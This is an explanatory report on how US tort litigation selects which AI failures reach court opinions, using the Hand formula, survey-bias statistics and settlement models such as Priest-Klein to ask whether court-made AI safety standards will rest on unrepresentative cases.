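# Whether court-made safety standards for AI will rest on unrepresentative failures

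## How a failure becomes a legal standard

Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully injured them, whether through a car crash, a surgical mistake or a faulty product. In the United States, it also covers injuries caused by artificial intelligence, largely by default, because legislatures have said little about how careful AI developers must be. Judges and juries decide that instead, one lawsuit at a time, and later courts build on earlier decisions.

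Courts rule only on disputes that someone brings to them and the parties do not settle. In this report, a failure is an event in which an AI system causes harm or creates a real risk of it, whether or not anyone sues. Only some failures lead to lawsuits, and fewer still end in a ruling on what the developer should have done. If those failures differ from the rest, a court-made standard (a rule about care that comes from judicial decisions rather than from a statute or regulation) may suit them but not the others. Statisticians call it a selection effect when the way cases come to light makes the observed ones differ from the whole population.

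### What an injured person has to prove

Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken. The person who sues, called the plaintiff, has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. An act can be risky without being negligent. Fathom, an AI policy group, gives the example of driving at night, which is not necessarily negligent, though driving at night far above the speed limit on a winding residential road could well be.

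The best-known test for where that line falls comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944, drifted onto a tanker whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and sank. The barge's attendant had left twenty-one hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he could have called over two tugs with pumps. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent when B is less than P times L.

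To illustrate the Hand formula with invented figures, suppose a developer could run an extra safety test for $50,000. Without the test, a release has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million injury that the test would prevent. The expected harm is $100,000, which is more than the test costs, so skipping it would be negligent. If the chance were 0.3%, the expected harm would be $30,000 and skipping the test would not be negligent. The result therefore depends on P, the probability of injury. P is a fact about all such releases, including those that go well, but the court sees only one that went badly.

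A product defect is a flaw in design, manufacture or warnings that makes a seller liable for the resulting injury. As OpenCasebook's *Products Liability* explains, these rules matter most where the plaintiff could not show that the defendant breached any ordinary duty of care. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of case law many courts adopt, recognises three kinds, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reproduces:

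- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, even if the maker took all possible care.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks, with the same consequence.

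The tests for design and warning defects are close to negligence, since both depend on what a reasonable maker would have done. A plaintiff who brings a product claim must still prove the defect. CALI includes a Texas case in which a new Ford truck's rear axle came apart and the jury found for the driver 11 to 1. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial in 2007 because the trial judge had not asked the jurors whether the truck deviated from Ford's own specifications. In Texas, a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect, so the plaintiff has to identify the specific flaw, which usually means paying experts.

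### Why the question falls to courts

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that tort law will largely govern advanced AI until there is stronger ex ante regulation, such as testing or approval requirements that apply before any harm occurs. He considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, so it remains unclear how far product liability extends to it. California and New York do require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, to have safety frameworks and report incidents. After an injury, however, a court must still decide whether the precautions in a developer's framework were enough.

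Industry custom alone cannot fill the gap, and the standard authority for this is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast missed a broadcast forecast of worsening weather because the masters' own radio sets did not work. The barges sank in the gale. Only one line supplied its tugs with receivers, and the statute on ships' radios concerned transmitters for calling help. Neither custom nor statute required a receiver, but the court still held the tug owner liable, noting that an adequate set cost little and that a whole trade may lag in adopting new devices. "Courts must in the end say what is required," Judge Learned Hand wrote. An AI developer that does not test for dangerous capabilities looks to be in much the same position as the tug owner.

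A ruling can affect people other than its parties by becoming precedent. Lower courts in the same system must follow it unless they can distinguish it, which means pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. Courts elsewhere may follow it if the reasoning persuades them. A jury's verdict sets no precedent, since jurors give no reasons and bind only the parties, so a standard that other developers can read and plan around requires a judge's written opinion. Fathom describes the precedent on AI as thin, and doubts that a ruling issued years after the safety choices in question will tell companies much about what reasonable care means by then.

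### Where failures drop out

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI system to summarise patients' records, the summary omits an allergy, and a patient receives a drug that makes her seriously ill. Much has to happen before any other developer learns from a court what the system's developer should have done.

She first has to notice the harm, and she may take the reaction for a turn in her illness. Then she, or someone acting for her, has to trace it to the AI system, when the file shows only a doctor's prescription. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) calls these steps naming (seeing that an experience was injurious) and blaming (holding someone responsible), and the next step claiming (asking that party for a remedy). Its example is asbestosis. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing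 after ten years, and they made no compensation claims until they came to see this as a problem. According to Felstiner and colleagues, most of the attrition happens in the early stages, and a person's social position affects who gets through. The asbestos workers shared a trade and a symptom, whereas people whom an AI system has harmed in scattered, individually small ways may never compare their experiences.

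The injured person next needs a lawyer. American injury lawyers commonly work for a share of the winnings, so a case with modest damages and expensive experts is a poor investment for them. Ramakrishnan argues that having to show exactly how a developer was careless adds cost and uncertainty, which lowers the settlement a plaintiff can expect and may deter her from suing at all. Other obstacles to filing include deadlines and contract terms that send disputes to private arbitration.

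Once the patient files suit, the developer can move to dismiss. The judge then assumes that her allegations are true and decides whether the law would give her a remedy. It helps that our patient's injury is bodily, because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan argues that if an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, the customer has no negligence claim without some change in doctrine. Courts can therefore dismiss claims over whole categories of failure at this stage, however common those failures are. The judge may write an opinion when dismissing a case, but an opinion holding that the developer owed no duty leaves open how much care would have been enough.

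If the suit survives, the parties may still settle without a ruling on who was right. At least one prominent suit over a chatbot settled after the judge had let it proceed. There is a large economic literature on which disputes settle, starting from the Priest-Klein model. According to *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, lawyers for one-off clients such as injury victims are often loyal first to the insurers' agents, judges and other lawyers they deal with repeatedly. For a case that does not settle to create a legal standard, the court must issue a written opinion on the standard of care, and other courts must adopt the rule in it.

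Seven of these steps lie between the failure and the opinion: someone must notice the failure, trace its cause, find a lawyer, file suit, survive the motion to dismiss, not settle, and get a written decision. Small advantages at each step multiply. A failure with a 60% chance of passing each step reaches an opinion 2.8% of the time, while one with a 40% chance does so 0.16% of the time, about a seventeenth as often.

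### Unrepresentative of what?

A sample of failures is unrepresentative with respect to some feature when the way failures enter the sample makes the feature's average in the sample differ from its average in the population. Applying this definition requires specifying the population, and at least three populations are worth distinguishing.

A set of court opinions can match one population of failures well and another very badly. One population counts every failure equally. Another weights each failure by its expected harm, which is the probability of injury times its size, so one near-catastrophe may outweigh thousands of minor errors. A third includes only the failures that a feasible precaution would prevent. The third comes closest to what a standard of care is for, because such a standard cannot prevent failures that no feasible precaution would prevent.

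The size of the mismatch follows from a formula that survey statisticians use for people who do not answer questionnaires. Let X be the feature of interest and s a failure's chance of reaching an opinion. Then:

sample mean − population mean = Cov(X, s) / E[s]

Here E[s] is the average chance across all failures, and the covariance, Cov(X, s), measures whether failures with a high X also tend to have a high s. Each failure enters the sample with probability s, so the average of X among opinions is about E[Xs]/E[s]. Subtracting the population average E[X] leaves (E[Xs] − E[X]E[s])/E[s], and the numerator is the covariance. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit this form to the statistician Jelke Bethlehem and note that it is an approximation. Kim and Wang (2018), in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*, give an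 exact version that uses the record of which cases entered the sample.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 failures are of type A, which is vivid and easy to trace, and each has a 5% chance of leading to an opinion. The other 900 are of type B, which is diffuse and hard to trace, and each has a 0.1% chance. The expected number of opinions is 5 for type A and 0.9 for type B. Type A therefore accounts for about 85% of opinions but only 10% of failures, a gap of about 75 percentage points. The formula gives the same gap. With X equal to 1 for type A and 0 for type B, the covariance is 0.00441 and the average chance is 0.0059, and the first divided by the second is about 0.75. The fifty-fold difference in chances between the types, though large, arises if type A is only about 1.75 times as likely as type B to pass each of the seven steps.

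Now suppose each type A failure carries $900,000 of expected harm and each type B failure $10,000, and feasible precautions would have prevented 10 type A failures and 490 type B failures. How representative the same opinions are then depends heavily on which population they are compared with.

| Population | Type A's share of it | Type A's share of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Failures by number | 10% | 85% |
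| Failures by expected harm | 91% | 85% |
| Failures a feasible precaution would prevent | 2% | 85% |

These court opinions track serious harm rather well, but they almost never deal with the failures that better care would prevent.

Under the formula, a low chance of reaching an opinion does not by itself create bias. If every failure had the same tiny chance, the covariance would be zero and the opinions would be a small but fair sample. Research on surveys supports this. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the share of people who did not respond and the bias in the results. It also stresses that bias belongs to a particular estimate, so the same sample can be accurate on one question and misleading on another. For instance, people who do volunteer work are more likely to answer surveys, which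 inflates estimates of volunteering in particular.

Scarcity magnifies the error that a given correlation produces. In the decomposition that Kim and Wang present, the error equals the correlation between the feature and entry into the sample, multiplied by the feature's standard deviation and by the square root of (1/f − 1), where f is the fraction of the population sampled. In the example, the correlation between being type A and reaching an opinion is only about 0.19. This correlation produces the 75-point error when 0.59% of failures reach an opinion. If half of all failures did, it would produce an error of about 6 points.

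### Why courts cannot simply correct for it

If a court knew each failure's chance of reaching an opinion, it could correct the distortion by weighting each opinion by one divided by that chance. Each type A opinion would count as 20 failures and each type B opinion as 1,000. The expected 5 type A opinions would then represent 100 failures and the expected 0.9 type B opinions would represent 900, which are the true numbers.

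Even with perfect knowledge, the estimate would be unreliable. *Worth Weighting?* (2017), a paper on survey experiments, notes that the standard estimator of this kind is unbiased but highly variable. In the example, there is a 41% chance that no type B failure reaches an opinion, and the court would then estimate that there were none. With one opinion its estimate would be 1,000, and with two it would be 2,000.

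Courts normally do not know how likely different failures are to reach them. Flygare and Hedlin could measure the bias in their survey of residents of Solna, Sweden, because the tax agency gave them the incomes of respondents and most nonrespondents. The average income was about 352,000 kronor across the sample and 383,000 among respondents. No agency keeps a comparable register of AI failures, and injuries that people never notice, or never trace to their source, leave the least evidence. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) write in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* that many unperceived injuries "simply have no hope of being recorded."

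Some failures have no chance of leading to a judicial opinion, so reweighting the existing opinions cannot account for them. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026), which deals with the same problem in genetics, warns against reweighting when some groups had effectively no chance of entering the sample or when researchers have not measured what drove selection. In the second case, reweighting may change the results and give a false impression that the bias is gone. A judge also cannot seek out the missing disputes, because her job is to decide the one before her.

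### A biased sample and a biased rule

None of this yet shows that the resulting law is wrong. A rule is biased if it systematically demands too much or too little care in the situations it governs. Courts can avoid such a rule even when the cases that reach an opinion are unrepresentative, and they can adopt one even when those cases are representative.

The Supreme Court's *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co* (1934) shows how a single case can produce a bad rule. In an earlier case, *Goodman*, the claim failed because the driver had not looked for a train, although he had a clear view of the track for eighteen feet. The Court added a remark that the facts did not require: a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is near must stop and get out of his vehicle. Then a train hit John Pokora, an ice dealer, at a crossing where parked boxcars blocked his view. The trial judge ruled against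 him without sending the case to the jury, and the appeals court upheld the ruling, relying on *Goodman*. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Cardozo wrote that getting out to look is uncommon, often futile and sometimes dangerous, because the train may arrive while the driver walks back to his seat. The Court limited *Goodman* and left such cases to juries. The problem came from applying a remark made about one set of facts to a different set, which could have happened even if *Goodman* had been picked at random from all the crossing accidents in the country.

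A badly skewed sample can also produce a rule that is sound for the failures it covers. Suppose the five type A opinions in the example each demand exactly the precautions that the Hand formula would justify for type A. Type B failures then have no rule of their own, which is a gap. The gap becomes a distortion if a later court applies the type A rule to type B, where the same precautions may cost more than the harm they prevent or may miss its cause. The selection formula measures the skew in the sample, but how much of that skew passes into the rule depends on how broadly judges write their opinions and how readily later courts distinguish new cases from earlier ones.

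## Models of which disputes go to trial

After an injured person sues, both sides can usually save money by settling, because a trial costs far more than a negotiation. Economists have therefore asked why any dispute goes to trial. William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould worked out the basic answer in separate papers in the early 1970s. Landes started from criminal cases in *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (1971), but the reasoning also applies to injury suits.

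### When a bargain fails

Let J be the damages a court would award and Pp the plaintiff's estimate of her probability of winning. If she goes to trial, she expects PpJ minus her trial costs, Cp. Settling costs her a smaller amount, Sp, mostly in lawyers' time. The lowest settlement she will accept is therefore PpJ − Cp + Sp.

The defendant makes the same calculation from the other side. Let Pd be the defendant's estimate of the probability that the plaintiff will win, Cd its trial costs and Sd its settlement costs. The most it will pay is PdJ + Cd − Sd. If her minimum is higher than its maximum, no settlement suits both of them and they go to trial. Writing C for the two sides' trial costs together and S for their settlement costs together, this happens when:

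Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

This is the Landes-Posner-Gould condition. The left side is how much more optimistic the plaintiff is than the defendant, and the right side is what they would jointly save by settling, as a share of the damages.

Suppose a suit against an AI developer involves damages of $3 million, combined trial costs of $0.6 million and combined settlement costs of $0.1 million. The threshold is 0.5/3, or about 0.167. If the plaintiff puts her chances at 60% and the developer puts them at 50%, they settle. If she puts them at 70% instead, they go to trial. The strength of the claim does not matter in itself. Two sides who agree on the plaintiff's chances will settle, for a large sum if they agree on 95% and a small one if they agree on 5%. Larger damages, however, lower the threshold. With damages of $30 million and the same costs, a disagreement of 2 percentage points would be enough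 for a trial, although in practice lawyers spend more when more is at stake.

The condition assumes that both sides care only about expected sums of money, and that they settle whenever some settlement would suit both. The second assumption is doubtful, since two sides that bluff can miss a deal both would have preferred to a trial.

### Why close cases go to trial

The Landes-Posner-Gould condition takes the two estimates as given. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explained why the estimates differ, and therefore which disputes are likely to produce different estimates.

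Their model places every dispute at a point y on a line, according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short. For an AI developer, y might measure how much reasonable safety testing it left out. The defendant becomes liable at the decision standard, y*, so the plaintiff wins every case at or beyond that point. Both sides know y*, but neither knows y exactly. Each side's estimate of y has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each side uses its estimate to calculate the probability that y lies beyond y*.

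An error of a given size in estimating y matters much more near the standard than far from it. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee 2025) illustrates this with two sides whose estimates differ by one standard deviation. If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the standard, she gives herself a 50% chance of winning. The defendant, whose estimate is one standard deviation lower, gives her 16%. That 34-point gap is twice the threshold in the $3 million example, so the two sides go to trial. If the plaintiff's estimate is instead two standard deviations below the standard, she gives herself 2.2% and the defendant gives her 0.1%. Those chances differ by only about 2 points, so the two sides settle.

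Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, give the example of a driver who is liable if she was going faster than 30 miles per hour. Each side's evidence about her speed is accurate to within about 5 miles per hour. If she was going 50, she may think it was 45 and the plaintiff may think it was 55, but they agree that she will lose. If she was going 30, she may think it was 25 and the plaintiff may think it was 35, and then each expects to win.

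With the threshold of 0.167, the model implies that a dispute exactly on the standard goes to trial about 35% of the time. The rate falls to about 11% at two standard deviations from the standard and about 2% at three. Even disputes exactly on the standard mostly settle, because a trial requires the plaintiff to rate her chances of winning well above the defendant's estimate of them, and half the time she rates them lower.

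If this is right, courts will rule mostly on developers whose precautions were arguably adequate. They will seldom rule on developers that ignored obvious dangers or that plainly did everything they should have. This sample of failures is heavily skewed, but it may help courts locate y*, since conduct near y* is the most informative about where it lies. The same rulings would be a poor guide to how common flagrant carelessness is.

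The band of tried cases widens with σ, and Lee and Klerman (2016) note in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* that the errors behind σ may reflect mistakes in interpreting the law as well as uncertainty about the facts. With so little precedent on AI, opposing lawyers could easily disagree about what reasonable care requires even when they agree on what the developer did. The model then implies that early AI trials will come from a wider band of conduct than later ones, when precedent has made outcomes easier to predict.

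### What became of the predictions

Klerman and Lee find five distinct hypotheses in Priest and Klein's article. Forty years of proofs and tests have treated them very differently.

| Hypothesis | Claim | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes | Holds in nearly every model, and most of the evidence supports it |
| Fifty-percent limit | As both sides predict outcomes more accurately, plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% | Proved for the original model, but with weak empirical support |
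| Fifty-percent bias | The win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True when predictions are very accurate, otherwise only for some distributions of disputes |
| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half the trials | Proved for the original model, with mixed and weak evidence |
| No inferences | Win rates at trial reveal nothing about the legal standard | False in many plausible settings |

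The fifty-percent prediction made the article famous. It follows from the model's symmetry, which makes a dispute slightly beyond the standard as likely to go to trial as one the same distance short of it. As the parties' predictions improve, the band of tried cases narrows around the standard, y*. A very narrow band contains about as many disputes on one side of the standard as on the other, whatever the distribution looks like elsewhere. Priest and Klein argued this with graphs and simulations, and Lee and Klerman proved it 32 years later.

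But fewer disputes reach trial as the parties' errors shrink, and if both sides knew y exactly, they would never disagree and would always settle. Only about 1% of American cases reached trial, so Priest and Klein inferred that the other 99% settled and thought that litigation was close to this limit. Later research found that many of that 99% end when a judge rules on a motion. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, which implies that the parties predict much less accurately than Priest and Klein supposed.

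Judges also write opinions on motions, including when they rule before trial that one side must win on the undisputed facts. The models treat every case as either settled or tried, so they only approximate which disputes lead to opinions.

Win rates have changed too much to fit a fixed 50%. Lahav and Siegelman report in *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate* (2019) that plaintiffs' win rate in adjudicated civil cases in American federal courts fell from 70% to 30% over the ten years from 1985. They attribute about 60% of the fall to changes in the kinds of cases the courts heard.

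Under the no-inferences hypothesis, plaintiffs' win rate in AI trials would not show whether courts were applying a strict or lenient standard. If the law became stricter on developers, they would settle more of the claims they now expected to lose, and the win rate at trial would stay the same. Klerman and Lee (2014) showed in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* that settlements fully offset the change in law only in the limit where the share of disputes going to trial approaches zero. Otherwise, a large enough shift in the law towards plaintiffs raises their win rate under a wide range of plausible assumptions. Siegelman and Donohue found evidence consistent with this in employment discrimination cases. They expected recessions to bring weaker suits, because dismissed workers who cannot find new jobs have more reason to sue, and found that plaintiffs' win rate at trial did fall.

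Gelbach (2016) argues in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* that this is too optimistic, because researchers can hardly tell the models that satisfy Klerman and Lee's conditions from those that do not. Assuming the conditions therefore comes close to assuming away the selection problem. A run of verdicts for AI developers would be some evidence of a lenient standard, but weak evidence without independent information about which claims settled.

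### When one side knows more

Priest and Klein's model assumes that both sides are equally well informed. But an AI developer usually knows which tests it ran, what they found and who decided to release the system, while someone injured by the system usually does not. Other models assume this kind of imbalance, and in them the disputes that go to trial are often not close.

Suppose half the developers facing a certain kind of claim were careful and half were careless, and only the developer knows which it was. A plaintiff has an 80% chance of winning at trial against a careless developer and a 20% chance against a careful one. Damages are again $3 million, each side's trial costs are $0.3 million, and settling is free. The plaintiff makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand.

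A careless developer expects a trial to cost it $2.7 million, with $2.4 million in damages and $0.3 million in its own costs. A careful one expects $0.9 million. If the plaintiff demands $0.9 million, both kinds settle. If she demands $2.7 million, only the careless ones settle, and she has to take the careful ones to trial, where she expects $0.3 million after subtracting her $0.3 million in costs from $0.6 million in damages. The higher demand brings her $1.5 million on average, more than the lower one, so she chooses it and only the careful developers go to trial. Plaintiffs win 20% of these trials, though they would have won 50% if all the disputes had been tried.

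This is a screening model, in which the less informed side makes an offer that sorts the better-informed side into types. Shavell used a two-type version in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996) to argue against the fifty-percent prediction. In the example, plaintiffs' win rate at trial equals the careful developers' chance of losing, whether that is 15% or 50%. When the plaintiff is the better-informed side, strong claims go to trial instead, and the win rate can be arbitrarily high. Shavell also showed that any win rate at trial is compatible with any win rate the settled cases would have had if tried.

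In signalling models the better-informed side makes the offer. A low offer suggests that the developer was careful, but careless developers would copy it if plaintiffs always accepted. Plaintiffs therefore have to reject low offers often enough to make copying unprofitable. In the version that Klerman and Lee analysed in 2014, which Gelbach restates, the probability of trial is:

1 − exp(−(1 − q)/K)

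Here q is the probability that the developer would lose, and K, which is 0.2 in the example, is total trial costs divided by damages. A developer certain to lose always settles. One with an 80% chance of losing goes to trial 63% of the time, and one with a 20% chance goes to trial 98% of the time. The sorting is less sharp than under screening, but careful developers are still overrepresented at trial.

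Shavell's result therefore refutes the fifty-percent prediction as a general rule, but it does not refute trial selection. Any win rate is possible because the cases that go to trial can differ from the rest in so many ways.

*Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Hylton 1993) predicted that plaintiffs would win less than half the time in fields where defendants know better than plaintiffs whether the legal standard was met. *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution* (Hylton 2005) argued that precedent in those fields would come disproportionately from cases in which the defendant had met the standard. Hylton's example is medical malpractice, where negligent doctors tend to settle and careful ones tend to fight, so the opinions mostly identify particular things a doctor may do without being negligent. He suggests that the accumulation of such opinions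 may partly explain why courts now judge doctors largely by the custom of their profession, a defence the court rejected when a tug owner raised it in *The T.J. Hooper*. If the same happened with AI, developers would gradually acquire a list of precautions that courts had found sufficient, but much less guidance on what was insufficient.

In an earlier model, from Hylton's *An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation* (2000), potential injurers first choose whether to comply with the standard. If none comply, no dispute reaches judgment. Plaintiffs know that every defendant was careless, so defendants can't pass for careful ones and have to offer close to the full value of the claim. If all comply, plaintiffs know that too and accept low offers. Disputes reach judgment only when some potential injurers comply and others don't. If every AI developer neglected a precaution, the result could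 therefore be many settlements and no judicial opinions, at least if plaintiffs knew that the neglect was universal and that courts would count it as negligence.

It is unclear which family of models describes real litigation better. *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* (Waldfogel, 1998) proposes a test. As the share of disputes that go to trial falls, plaintiffs' win rate should approach 50% if honest disagreement drives trials, and 0 or 100% if private information does. According to Lee and Klerman, Waldfogel's data fitted the Priest-Klein model, which is based on honest disagreement, better. Hylton reads other data as favouring private information. Plaintiffs won 25% of product liability trials based on tort but 57% of those based on contract, such as claims that a product failed to perform as its warranty promised. He doubts that unequal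 stakes explain the difference, because the sellers had reputations to protect in both. The maker knows far more than the buyer about whether a design was careless, whereas both sides can read a warranty.

Gelbach's theoretical work suggests that such evidence may never settle the matter. He proved that a generalised Priest-Klein model, in which costs and stakes vary from case to case, can reproduce the trial pattern of any model that specifies the parties' beliefs, their chances of going to trial and the resulting win rates. Klerman and colleagues modelled disputes in which each side has some information and one makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They found that close cases still go to trial, but that the side making the offer wins more than half of them.

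In AI suits, much probably depends on whether the case has gone through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Before discovery, the developer has a large informational advantage. Afterwards, the plaintiff has seen at least some of the test results, and the remaining disagreement may look more like the kind in Priest and Klein's model.

### When one side has more to lose

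A company whose system has injured many people in similar ways can lose more from a trial than the plaintiff wins, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that the two amounts are equal. Lee and Klerman give product liability as an example of asymmetric stakes, because a judgment can damage the maker's reputation and help plaintiffs in other cases. In patent litigation, the plaintiff can have more at stake, because a patent holder who loses may also lose the ability to sue anyone else over the same invention.

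If the defendant would lose α times J, the condition for trial becomes Pp − αPd > (C − S)/J. Return to the developer with J of $3 million and a threshold of 0.167, and suppose that a loss would cost it three times J once the related suits are counted. Two plaintiffs sue it:

- One has a strong claim. She puts her chances at 0.8 and the developer puts them at 0.6.
- The other has a weak claim. She puts her chances at 0.30 and the developer puts them at 0.03.

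With equal stakes both go to trial, since the gaps of 0.20 and 0.27 exceed the threshold. With the developer's stakes tripled, the left side of the condition becomes 0.8 − 1.8, or −1.0, for the strong claim, which now settles. For the weak claim it becomes 0.30 − 0.09, or 0.21, which is still above the threshold. In money, if the two sides bear equal trial costs and equal settlement costs:

| Claim | Plaintiff's minimum | Developer's maximum, equal stakes | Developer's maximum, tripled stakes |
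|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $2.15m | $2.05m (trial) | $5.65m (settlement) |
| Weak | $0.65m | $0.34m (trial) | $0.52m (trial) |

The pattern does not depend on these particular claims. Since Pp cannot exceed 1, the developer with tripled stakes never goes to trial when it puts the plaintiff's chance of winning above about 28%. With equal stakes, the limit is 83%. If disputes are spread evenly along Priest and Klein's line, plaintiffs win half the trials when stakes are equal and a little over a fifth when the defendant's stakes are tripled.

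Unequal stakes can seriously skew precedent. If the stakes are equal, a judge might hear both claims and explain why one developer's precautions were inadequate and another's were not. When they are unequal, only the weak claim reaches the judge, who will probably find that the developer did enough. After many such suits, a later court would find many precedents on adequate care and few on inadequate care, even if most of the injured people had strong claims, and even though each opinion could be correct on its own facts.

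Liability can still deter developers when precedent is weak. The developer in the example would pay up to $5.65 million to settle a claim worth $3 million in damages, so it has good reason to avoid another strong claim. But other developers learn little from that payment, particularly if its terms are confidential.

The law professor Marc Galanter described the same process without algebra ten years before Priest and Klein's article, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He divided litigants into one-shotters, such as car accident victims, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, such as insurance companies, who handle many similar cases. A one-shotter cares about the money in her own case, while a repeat player also cares about the rule that will govern its future cases and can give up money in one suit to get a better rule or avoid a worse one. It settles cases that look likely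 to produce an unfavourable rule and fights those that look likely to produce a helpful one. Galanter therefore expected precedent to favour repeat players, even with impartial judges.

Galanter's account is broader than the stakes model because it includes advantages in expertise, planning and access to specialists as well as the incentive to settle. It also explains why a developer might fight strong claims. A repeat player has a bargaining reputation, and if it always pays generously, it may attract more suits. The stakes model leaves this out because it assumes that only losing a case affects later ones.

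Plaintiffs can be repeat players too. A law firm with thousands of similar clients, or an advocacy group that wants a ruling more than a payment, may value a victory at several times J. If both sides had three times J at stake, the condition would be 3(Pp − Pd) > 0.167, and a disagreement of about 6 percentage points would be enough for a trial. The strong claim would then go to trial instead of settling. How much AI precedent favours developers may therefore depend on who represents the injured people.

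The theoretical case for asymmetric stakes is stronger than the evidence. A study by Kessler and colleagues, which Klerman and Lee regard as one of the more rigorous tests, found plaintiffs' win rate only 3.8% lower where defendants had more at stake, a result of borderline statistical significance. Low win rates in malpractice trials fit the hypothesis, but they fit the private-information models equally well, since doctors have both reputations to protect and better knowledge of what they did. Hylton combined asymmetric stakes with private information and found that the two can have opposite effects. A plaintiff with more at stake will press harder against careless defendants, though in his model careful ones remain overrepresented at trial.

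### Failures that never become disputes

All of these models start with disputes, after somebody has noticed an injury and blamed a defendant for it. Some economists start slightly earlier. Eisenberg and Farber's *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997) models which potential claims become lawsuits, assuming that individuals differ more than companies do in how costly they find it to sue. The most litigious people file even when their claims are poor, so individuals' suits should go to trial more often and succeed less often than companies' suits. Data from more than 200,000 federal civil cases generally supported these predictions.

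Hylton's model from 2000 also includes the decision to sue. A victim files only if her expected award exceeds her costs, so her loss must be greater than her costs divided by her chance of winning (Cp/Pp). With costs of $300,000 and a 30% chance of winning, she needs a loss of more than $1 million. If an AI system cost a thousand people $10,000 each, none of them would sue alone, even though the total harm would be $10 million. The model still assumes that everyone involved observes the loss once it happens, so it excludes cases like that of a hospital patient who mistakes a drug reaction for a turn in her illness.

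Failures that never become disputes can easily skew the case law more than settlement does. Suppose that half of all vivid, easily traced failures become disputes but only 1% of diffuse ones do. For the case law to reflect how often each kind occurs, disputes over diffuse failures would have to produce opinions fifty times as often as disputes over vivid ones, and nothing in settlement bargaining would cause that.

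## Models of whether litigation improves the law

A skewed supply of cases might improve the law. In 1977 the economist Paul Rubin and the law professor George Priest, who later built the Priest-Klein model, published adjacent articles arguing that the selection of disputes for litigation makes judge-made rules better over time. If they are right, the disputes that reach a judge disproportionately expose bad rules.

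Both 1977 articles tried to explain Richard Posner's claim that the common law (the rules judges build up through their decisions) tends towards efficiency. An efficient rule minimises the combined cost of harm, precautions and running the legal system. Posner's own explanation was that judges can do little to redistribute wealth, so they may as well try to increase it. As Rubin (1998) notes in *Judge Made Law*, a survey of the field, economists found this unconvincing because it assumes that judges prefer efficient rules. In the 1977 models, the law would improve even if judges chose between rules by tossing a coin.

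### Why litigants might challenge bad rules more often

Rubin's argument concerns parties who expect to face the same legal question again. For example, a health insurer might pay for injuries caused by an AI records system and have no contract with the system's developer. Under the current rule, the insurer bears the losses. It can reduce them only by paying for second reviews, whereas the developer could prevent the same errors more cheaply. Making developers liable would save the insurer $5 million over the coming years and cost the developer $2 million. A settlement would end the present dispute but leave the rule in place, wasting $3 million.

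If the insurer has a 30% chance of getting the rule changed, a trial is worth 0.3 × $3 million, or $0.9 million, to the two sides together. A trial costs them only $0.6 million, so they go to court. Once the rule has changed, the developer would gain only $2 million from changing it back and the insurer would lose $5 million, so the insurer can afford to pay the developer not to challenge it. The two sides therefore keep going to court until the bad rule is replaced, and then they settle.

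This requires both sides to have substantial interests in future cases. Miceli (2008) re-examines the argument in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits* and points out that if the parties were never going to face the question again and agreed about the likely result, they would always settle and the law would never change. An injured patient has no future cases to think about, so if the developer does, only the developer has that reason to seek a favourable rule. In 1982 the economist Jack Hirshleifer generalised this point, arguing that the law may come to favour whichever group can most easily organise and pay for litigation, whether or not its preferred rule is efficient. Rubin came to accept much of this criticism, and later argued with Martin Bailey that plaintiffs' lawyers had shaped modern American tort law.

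Priest's version assumes that the two sides disagree about their chances of winning and that inefficient rules cause larger losses. Under the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, this combination makes a trial more likely, so judges see inefficient rules more often and have more chances to replace them. This holds even if neither side has an interest in future cases.

### What happens when the challenger loses

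Landes and Posner (1978), in *Adjudication as a Private Good*, objected that neither argument treats precedent realistically. In Rubin's model, a successful challenge replaces the bad rule outright, and a failed one leaves the law unchanged. Landes and Posner assumed instead that each ruling shifts the balance of precedents a little in the direction the court decides. A failed challenge then strengthens the bad rule by adding a precedent in its favor.

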